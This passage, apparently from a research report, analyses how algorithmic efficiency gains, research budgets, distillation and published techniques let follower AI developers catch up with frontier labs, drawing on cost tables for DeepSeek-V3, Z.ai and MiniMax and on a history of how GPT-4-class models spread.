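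It would help to know whether harm from dangerous capabilities depends on reaching a fixed level or on being ahead. Fogelson and colleagues' example of a fixed level is the ability to help reliably with a known dangerous protocol. A developer that reaches that level late is as dangerous as one that reached it first, so the number of capable developers matters even if the leaders are years ahead. The harm from attacks on computer networks may depend more on being ahead, because defenders' tools improve too.

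The assumption of equal access can be tested by estimating algorithmic progress separately for leaders and followers. If leaders' secret techniques made a big difference, followers' efficiency should improve more slowly than leaders'. MIRI's catch-up rate of 16-fold or more is higher than the sixfold that Ho, Denain and colleagues found for the best models. This suggests that lack of access to those techniques isn't slowing followers, but the two analyses use different methods and data.

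The rebound argument would be much weaker if the leaders' training budgets stopped growing while algorithms kept improving, especially if their revenue was still rising. On a capability scale with no maximum score, followers with constant budgets would then stop falling further behind, but they would need larger budgets or better methods than the leaders to catch up.

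## Do algorithmic efficiency gains reach developers without frontier compute?

Gains from published techniques mostly reach developers without frontier compute, at least those that can spend a few million dollars on a training run. But the largest gains of the past decade grow with the size of the run, so the leading developers have benefited more from the same techniques. Forecasters who project falling training costs usually assume that everyone's efficiency improves equally. If it doesn't, their projections are too optimistic about small developers.

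### Two kinds of advance

Researchers measure an advance by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method

Both methods must reach the same performance. If the old one takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP and the new one takes 10^20, the efficiency gain is threefold.

A scale-independent advance gives roughly the same gain in small and large training runs, so it cuts every developer's costs by about the same factor. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, sped up training of the tiny networks of 2016, and today's largest models still use it or a close variant.

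A scale-dependent advance helps more as compute grows, and in a small run it may be useless or even harmful. The main example is the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models. Its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads text one token at a time. A Transformer processes all the tokens at once and relates each one to the others, which is a lot of overhead for a tiny model but is worthwhile in a large one. Advances like this widen the gap between developers with more compute and those with less, even if everyone knows about them.

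### Tests on small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues sorted seven well-known techniques into these two groups and estimated each one's gain from published results. They then tested five of the techniques by training small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They measured the gain as the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they used its own best loss as the target.

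| Technique | Kind | Gain in published results | Gain at 50M parameters | Gain at 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | scale-dependent | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | scale-dependent | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | scale-dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | scale-dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
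| Layer normalization | scale-independent | 1.7 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | scale-independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | scale-independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | scale-independent | none given | 3.48 | 1.80 |

(Mixture of experts activates only part of a model for each token. Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory when the finished model runs. Rotary embeddings encode the distance between tokens.)

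FlashAttention does the same arithmetic but moves less data, so it shortens training without reducing the number of FLOP. It cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger one.

The two scale-dependent techniques made the small model worse and the larger one only slightly worse. This fits the theory, but neither technique helped at either size. The large gains in the table all come from other papers. The supposedly scale-independent techniques helped at both sizes, but their combined gain nearly halved when the model doubled in size, whereas a scale-independent gain should stay about the same. Two sizes so close together can't establish a trend, and the runs stopped well short of the roughly 600,000 steps that full training takes.

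Some of the results for the larger model also look inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the unmodified model. By the paper's definition, its gain should be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96. If the loss figures are right, sparse attention already helped at 110 million parameters, which would strengthen the case that its benefit depends on scale.

### How much past progress depended on scale

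Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team led by Hans Gundlach at MIT ran experiments to try to explain that gain.

The team first took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped single components for older ones. Most of the differences were small. Rotary embeddings gave a gain of 1.44×, a newer activation function gave 1.17×, and the choice of learning-rate schedule changed almost nothing. The gains also didn't stack. Four changes whose separate gains multiply to 3.4× gave only 1.3× together. By contrast, Sanderson and colleagues' three techniques stacked almost fully, though the two studies combined different techniques.

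Next, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

Transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 × FLOP^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 × FLOP^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer:

gain ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6) × FLOP^0.388

FLOP here is the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in it multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

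| Transformer's training compute | Compute an LSTM needs to match it |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6 times as much |
| 10^18 FLOP | 90 times as much |
| 10^20 FLOP | 540 times as much |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3,200 times as much |

The other strongly scale-dependent change was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, which DeepMind published in 2022. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for the 2023 frontier, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla scaling for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, total algorithmic progress may have been only about twentyfold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

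These large numbers assume that the curves hold for five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which Epoch AI notes stayed below 10^17 FLOP. When the team varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case.

The original Transformer paper allows a check on the fitted curves. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that, on English-to-French translation, the Transformer matched rivals that had used 23 and 52 times as much compute. The curves would predict about 145 and 310 times as much. The comparison is rough because translation is a different task and the rivals weren't plain LSTMs, but it suggests that the curves may overstate the gain at larger scales.

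Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found negligible changes in scaling exponents in their own data, with fitted rates of change of about 0.001 to 0.01. This is weaker evidence against scale dependence than it sounds, because the exponents for LSTMs and Transformers differ by only 0.026. Their method also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, and that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

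Even if past progress depended on scale, future progress may not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found techniques suited to large runs because runs were getting larger. On this view, researchers with less compute would have found more techniques that work at small scale. Nobody has tested this, and it would be hard to test because compute grew throughout the period.

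### Better data

The experiments above kept the training data fixed, but better data may be the larger source of gains, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea using one published model recipe and one published dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 and OpenWebText to OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

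Over the period, newer data alone improved efficiency 12-fold, and newer recipes alone improved it 3.7-fold. The newest data and recipe together improved it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The two gains overlap, since multiplying them would give 44-fold. The combined yearly gain is about half the usual estimate of threefold.

Anyone can get this 15-fold gain, since every ingredient is public and the training runs are tiny. The gain may be smaller in larger models. Patel and Han think careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large models can absorb almost any text. If they are right, better data helps small developers more than large ones, whereas the Transformer helped large developers more.

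### What counts as a small run

A run of 10^18 FLOP takes one H100 about an hour and costs about $2 at $2 per GPU-hour. Patel and Han's largest runs would cost about $20 each. The finding in these studies that small developers miss out on algorithmic progress therefore applies to runs that a student could pay for. A developer with $1 million can buy about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 40 times the compute that Gundlach's team used for the 2023 frontier. Developers with that budget get nearly all the benefit of the Transformer, and none of them are choosing between it and an LSTM.

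The number of capable developers depends more on whether newer techniques work much better at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^24. If a new technique's gain grew with compute as fast as the Transformer's did, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would get about a sixth of the leader's gain. That would be a handicap, but if the technique cut the leader's compute needs by a factor of 12, it would still halve the follower's.

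There is little direct evidence at these scales. Gundlach's team treats mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that found gains of sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and twentyfold at 10^20. In both, the gain kept growing with compute. Forethought thinks the benefit of reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, though it says there is no conclusive evidence. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and small models often don't. By contrast, the Muon optimizer, a newer method for adjusting a model's parameters, seems to have almost the same benefit at every scale studied so far.

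### How much compute it takes to find a technique

Rich developers could be the only ones able to discover some techniques that help everyone. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, both open-weight models with detailed technical reports. For each technique, it adds up the compute used in the experiments described in the paper that introduced it.

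Half of the 36 methods would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with hardware no faster than eight H100s. Nine took negligible compute because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and need only a short test. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips, which would cost about $75 at today's prices. The most expensive method, developed by Meta, trains a model to predict several tokens ahead and took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $720,000.

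This is compatible with the finding that most gains depend on scale, because a technique can take little compute to discover and still need a lot of compute to deliver its gains. Gundlach's team estimates that the Transformer accounts for 72% of the measured progress, and it took some of the least compute to discover of any technique on Barnett's list. The Chinchilla rule took over 2,000 times as much, and a compute limit at GPT-2's level would have prevented its discovery. Counting techniques also gives each one the same weight, so half of the techniques could account for much more or much less than half of the gain.

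Barnett's totals are too low in one respect, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Those larger tests can reverse a small-scale result. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests can also miss useful techniques. In Sanderson and colleagues' results for sparse attention, a researcher who tested only the 50-million-parameter model would have dropped a technique that was useful.

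Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that access to large-scale compute is a major research advantage. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

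Among new algorithmic techniques that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That would cost roughly $2 million per technique, which a mid-sized company could afford but few universities could.

### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which matched Llama 3.1 405B. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of Meta's total for Llama.

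| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Chips | H800 | H100 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $5.6 million | $62 million |

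The compute figures come from the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token. By that formula, DeepSeek performed about as many operations per chip-hour as Meta did, so almost the entire saving came from doing fewer operations. The two companies used similar amounts of data, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only 37 billion parameters for each token, about 5.5% of its total.

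Matching Meta's work per chip-hour was an achievement because DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly halves the data that chips must store and send. Its multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens. DeepSeek also used a new way to balance work among the experts without the usual penalty term in training, and predicting more than one token ahead gave the model more to learn from each passage.

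Mixture of experts explains why the run was cheap, but it can't be the only reason the result was so good. Sanderson and colleagues put its gain at about sevenfold in a controlled comparison, while Gundlach's team estimates only twofold. The rest of the elevenfold difference probably came from DeepSeek's other techniques and its choice of data, and perhaps from weaknesses in Meta's recipe. The two models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

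DeepSeek said the 2.788 million GPU hours cover only the official training run and exclude earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The South China Morning Post reported that the run used 2,048 chips, which implies about 57 days of training. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, shared with its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek bought the H800s before the US banned their export to China in 2023.

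Training DeepSeek-V3 took engineering skill as well as money and chips. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, only three to five other laboratories had carried out many of the same engineering optimizations well. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer can match a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it is therefore weak evidence that anyone with $6 million could have done the same in 2024.

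### How much is public

DeepSeek developed five of the 17 techniques that Barnett lists for V3. The other 12, including the Transformer, rotary embeddings and 8-bit training, came from other people's published work. DeepSeek then published its own methods, so later developers could use all 17.

Companies produced 29 of Barnett's 36 techniques and academic groups produced seven. Google researchers introduced several of the older techniques, including the Transformer, but the latest one from Google dates from May 2023 and the latest from OpenAI from 2022. Of the eight from 2024, DeepSeek contributed five, Meta two and an academic group one. Part of this shift arises because Barnett studied models by Meta and DeepSeek, and developers tend to cite their own work. Still, it is consistent with how little the leading companies have disclosed about their models since GPT-4.

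Nobody outside those companies knows how much better their unpublished methods are, and Barnett's list includes only published techniques. Data is probably the hardest gain to copy. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice environments for reinforcement learning, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. A follower can learn from a paper how to filter web text, but still has to buy or build data of this kind.

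Followers therefore get many of their new methods from other followers, mostly companies that release open-weight models. If those companies stopped publishing, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-4, developers without frontier compute would keep the methods they already have, but new gains would reach them more slowly.

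## What does a follower have to spend beyond the final training run?

Final training runs make up only about a tenth to a quarter of what developers spend on research compute, so the cost of one run is a poor guide to what a new developer must spend. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026. According to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the model has 18 billion active parameters and a pre-training corpus of about 30 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts pre-training at 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Z.ai spent about $317 million on research and development in the first half of 2026.

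That budget paid for several models, so a fair comparison has to add up all of a company's final runs over the same period.

### Final runs as a share of research compute

Denain and Wu made this comparison for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, a Chinese developer of language and video models. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on research compute, but Z.ai and MiniMax had to when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

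| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | H2 2024 to H1 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Research compute per dollar of final runs | $10.40 | $4.40 | $8.10 |

The rest went to synthetic data, experiments at various scales, and models that the companies never released. A final run here includes both pre-training and post-training.

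Companies pay for a model's development months before its release, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later. They took most compute figures from Epoch AI's database and converted them to dollars with the formula given earlier, drawing utilization and price at random 50,000 times. In each draw they used the same price and utilization for every model, so errors in either don't average out across models.

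The OpenAI figure depends on how many years its research spending was spread over and on the cost of GPT-4.5's final run. According to investor documents from September 2024, the company's compute spending was $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research part spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes actual research spending $2 billion. Three years would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the share for final runs to 8%. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and prices, GPT-4.5's run cost about $390 million, or about four-fifths of OpenAI's final-run spending.

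MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax disclosed too little to calculate the model's compute, so Denain and Wu estimate that the run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They think this is reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue. They say Hailuo 02 was about 40% of the company's training total, but $18 million is more than half of the $32 million in the table. Medians of skewed estimates don't have to add up, but the mismatch shows how imprecise these estimates are.

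Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share of MiniMax's research budget spent on final training runs to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps its experiments in the budget. If Hailuo's share of the research budget matched its share of revenue, the figure for MiniMax's other models would be about 18%.

The budget figures for the two Chinese companies may also be too low. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, which would leave nothing for the last quarter of 2024. It puts Z.ai's at $183 million for the first half of 2025, leaving only $33 million for the previous six months. At their 2025 rates, a full year's budget would be about $190 million for MiniMax and $370 million for Z.ai, and the shares spent on final runs would fall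 to about 17% and 7%.

These are all shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a long final run does.

### Can a follower skip the experiments?

Leaders have to try many ideas to find the few that work at scale. A follower should be able to skip much of this experimentation, because it can read published papers, hire people who know the methods, study the leader's model, or learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu call this the catch-up hypothesis. If it is right, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do.

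Some followers have imitated leading models using less compute. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar one within seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the team's system took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, though it was less accurate. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, which came out first.

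The shares only partly fit the hypothesis. MiniMax's is higher than OpenAI's, as predicted, but Z.ai's is about the same. Three companies would be too few to test the hypothesis even if the estimates were precise, and the choice of spending period or the treatment of one video model can change the result. The share is also an imperfect test because a follower may choose to do original research. DeepSeek, for example, developed several new techniques for V3.

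In absolute terms, followers spend less on experiments. Z.ai spent about $190 million on research compute outside its final runs, and OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion. Some of that 24-fold difference must reflect what Z.ai learned from others, and some reflects how many more things OpenAI was working on.

These overheads delay new developers. Suppose the cost of a given capability falls about 4.5-fold a year, as it would given a threefold algorithmic gain and the newer hardware rate. A developer that must pay 4.4 to 10.4 times the cost of its final runs would reach that capability one to one and a half years later than one that pays only for the runs. The delay should be shorter for old capabilities, because most of the useful methods are already public.

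### Staff, data and post-training

Research compute was the largest cost at both Chinese companies in 2025, as it was at Anthropic. The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Q1 to Q3 2025 | Z.ai, H1 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
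| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Anthropic column comes from press reports of the company's own projections, so it is less reliable than the other two.

In the first half of 2026, MiniMax paid its 568 employees $68.9 million including shares, up from $35.9 million a year earlier, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Z.ai paid its 981 employees about $72 million, roughly the same as a year earlier. That is about $240,000 a year per person at MiniMax and $146,000 at Z.ai. An American follower would probably pay more, since Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

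Data is the hardest cost to see. Dolphin Research, which analyses companies for investors, found that the filings reveal little about it. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that MiniMax outsources data labelling, and those payments could be anywhere in the "other" row. Because that row also covers marketing, purchased data probably cost MiniMax well under $86 million in nine months, whereas leading American developers spend billions.

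Followers also make data with their own models, so part of what they spend on data goes to compute. At Z.ai, one model writes problems and solutions, another tests them, and people spot-check the ones that pass.

Post-training lets a follower improve a model without paying for a new pre-training run. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2 and differs only in a month of scaled-up post-training. On a coding test Z.ai designed, the share of tasks completed rose by more than 50%. The comparison is useful because only the post-training changed, but Z.ai sells the model and has an interest in the result.

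### How much does distillation save?

A follower can also save money by training on a stronger model's outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that people now use "distillation" loosely. The term originally meant training the weaker model to match the stronger one's full probability distribution. Companies today mostly collect a model's answers and use them as synthetic training data.

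The allegations of 2026 began in February, when OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, Just Security reports. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing the same with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, and outsiders can't easily check its attributions.

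In April the US government similarly accused China of taking American AI companies' intellectual property on an industrial scale, Reuters reported in *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). Several US agencies followed with an advisory in September. China's commerce ministry called the advisory's allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models, CNA reported in *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

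The practice is well documented. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs.

There is much less evidence on how much money it saves. Epoch AI looked at smaller Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, distillation replaced several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it replaced hundreds of times as much or more. The gains also depend on the size of the model:

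| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A small model can learn school-style mathematics from a larger one much more easily than it can learn science. A saving measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the cost of matching a model's overall ability.

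Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used other improvements, so distillation saved at most sixfold in that case. Epoch AI bases its guess that distillation saves several-fold, but probably not tenfold, on evidence like this.

The amount of data differs greatly between the accused companies. If each exchange with Claude contained about 10,000 tokens, an assumption Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. For comparison, the Qwen models learned from about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. MiniMax's total is large enough to matter for post-training. DeepSeek's is small, although Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, and grades can be valuable in small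 quantities.

Saving on final runs also has a limited effect on the whole budget. If MiniMax's final runs would have cost five times as much without distillation, its research compute would have come to about $270 million instead of $141 million. Distillation would then have cut the budget by roughly half, assuming it saved nothing on experiments.

Many researchers doubt that Chinese developers depend on distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from frontier models are a good way to get a model started on reasoning, but that Chinese progress would not slow much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing these outputs would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

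Followers that lost access to the leading closed models could still distill from other models. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert notes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. Western developers use them too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes one that legally used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi as a teacher.

### What it costs to keep up

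A competitive follower here means a developer whose best model is no more than about seven months behind the leaders. Chinese models as a group trailed by about that much in August 2026, according to the Bank of Finland's BOFIT *Weekly Review 34/2026*. Z.ai qualifies on cyber capabilities, one of the more demanding measures, where Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The case for counting MiniMax is weaker, but its spending is similar to Z.ai's.

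| Yearly rate | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development, 2025 | $253 million | $440 million (from H1) |
| Research and development, 2026 (from H1) | $590 million | $630 million |
| All operating costs, 2026 (from H1) | $900 million | $930 million |

The research and development figures include salaries as well as compute. The last row adds the costs of marketing, administration and serving customers, which an independent company can't avoid for long if it wants investors to keep funding it.

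About $600 million a year has been enough to stay a competitive follower in 2026, with a plausible range of $300 million to $1 billion. The low end is for a developer that makes only language models, or that belongs to a larger company and can share its chips and data. The high end includes the full cost of running a business. The estimate is based on two Chinese companies that succeeded in raising money, and it doesn't account for developers that spent as much and fell behind.

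Even $600 million is less than a fiftieth of what Anthropic now spends on compute each year, but it is about a hundred times the estimated pre-training cost of GLM-5.3-Flash. It is also rising quickly. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) describes plans to spend about $93 million a month more on research and infrastructure until the end of 2027. Added to the company's rate in early 2026, that would come to about $1.7 billion a year.

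## How did the spread of GPT-4-class capability compare with forecasts?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the only close precedent for how long rivals might take to match it was GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in May 2020. GPT-4-class capability spread faster than that precedent suggested. Forecasts of particular events were accurate to within a few months. Only one person is known to have predicted the number of GPT-4's rivals, and their guess was about half the number that later appeared on the main leaderboard.

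### The GPT-3 precedent

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* came out in December 2022, three months before GPT-4. In it, Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar language models to find out how other developers had caught up.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication but didn't publish the result until December 2021. Openly shared models took longer. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, came 23 months after GPT-3's publication and was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks. Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, which Cottier estimated at hundreds to thousands of people. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no clearly better model was available for anyone to download immediately.

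| | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final training run for a GPT-3 equivalent fell about sevenfold in two years, largely because Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI had used. Cottier calculated that Meta could have saved more by following the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which would have cut the compute needed about threefold.

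Few organizations built such a model even at the lower price. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known one came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, working alone or with a university or state body. The main obstacle was getting compute, followed by finding engineers with experience of training at this scale. A larger compute budget could partly make up for less skill. A team with about $2 million for compute needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had, while a team with about $10 million could afford some failed runs and get by with about four people who had two years of relevant experience between them.

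Data and algorithms held developers back much less, because data was cheap and most algorithmic insights were public. Publicity about GPT-3 sped up imitation the most, ahead of open-source software for large training runs and compute donated by sponsors. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data and, according to Rethink Priorities, lacked only the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful.

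Cottier also predicted, with low to medium confidence, that the top three developers (Google, DeepMind and OpenAI) would become more secretive, which he gave a 70% chance, and that compute would stay the most important input. The first prediction came true almost at once, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without saying how it had trained the model. If secrecy had been a strong barrier, GPT-4 should have spread more slowly than GPT-3.

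### From one developer to 18

For most of 2023, GPT-4-class capability did seem to be spreading slowly. At the end of that year, more than nine months after GPT-4's release, Willison observed that no other lab had produced a better model.

GPT-4's lead disappeared within a few weeks in early 2024. On March 8, Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, counted four new models from four companies with benchmark scores near or above GPT-4's: Google's Gemini 1.5 (February 15), Mistral Large (February 26), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (March 4) and Inflection-2.5 (March 7). He thought Mistral Large might fall slightly short. None of the four had downloadable weights. Later that month, Claude 3 became the first model from another company to pass GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, and Willison (2024) remarked that GPT-4 was over a year old and "it took that year for anyone else to catch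 up."

By the end of 2024, 70 models from 18 organizations, including OpenAI, ranked above the original GPT-4.

On July 23, 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model that matched GPT-4. This came 16 months after GPT-4, compared with 23 months for GPT-3, and this time anyone could get the weights without applying to Meta for researcher access. Meta used almost twice GPT-4's estimated training compute. DeepSeek's V3 matched Llama five months later with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

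Many more people could run a GPT-4-class model than could train one. By December 2024, Willison was running Llama 3.3 70B, which he considered GPT-4-class, on a 2023 laptop with 64 GB of memory. The same laptop could barely run a GPT-3-class model in March 2023.

### A later count

On December 5, 2025, 26 organizations probably had a model that scored above the original GPT-4 on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the successor to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. It lists the organization and score of each of 280 entries but not the model names. The original GPT-4 is probably the OpenAI entry in 162nd place, with 1,286 points, which has about the right number of votes for that model. If it was instead the OpenAI entry nine places lower, the count would be 27.

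| Date | Organizations at or above the original GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1 | Willison's judgement |
| March 2024 | 5 | Willison's judgement, from benchmarks and use |
| End of 2024 | 18 | Chatbot Arena |
| December 2025 | 26 | LMArena |

Nine organizations were new since the end of 2024: Moonshot, Baidu, Meituan, MiniMax, Ant Group, StepFun, Microsoft, Inception AI and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The first six are Chinese. Princeton University dropped out. Its model scored 1,278 points, eight fewer than GPT-4, a difference well within the margin of error.

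The number of organizations grew by 17 in 2024 and by only eight the following year. In that second year, the number of leaderboard entries above GPT-4 rose from 70 to 161, partly because the leaderboard lists several versions of the same model. Most of the growth in entries came from organizations already counted, as it did for models above 10^25 FLOP.

By November 22, 2026, the leaderboard, now called Arena, had 427 entries (Arena, 2026). Its recommended models include MiMo-V2.6-Pro from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that had no entry a year earlier. At least 27 organizations, and probably several more, have therefore had a model at this level.

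### Which of them trained their own model?

At least two of the 18 organizations on the 2024 list qualified by adapting another organization's model. NexusFlow, a start-up, built its Athene models by further training Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A Princeton group did the same with Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google.

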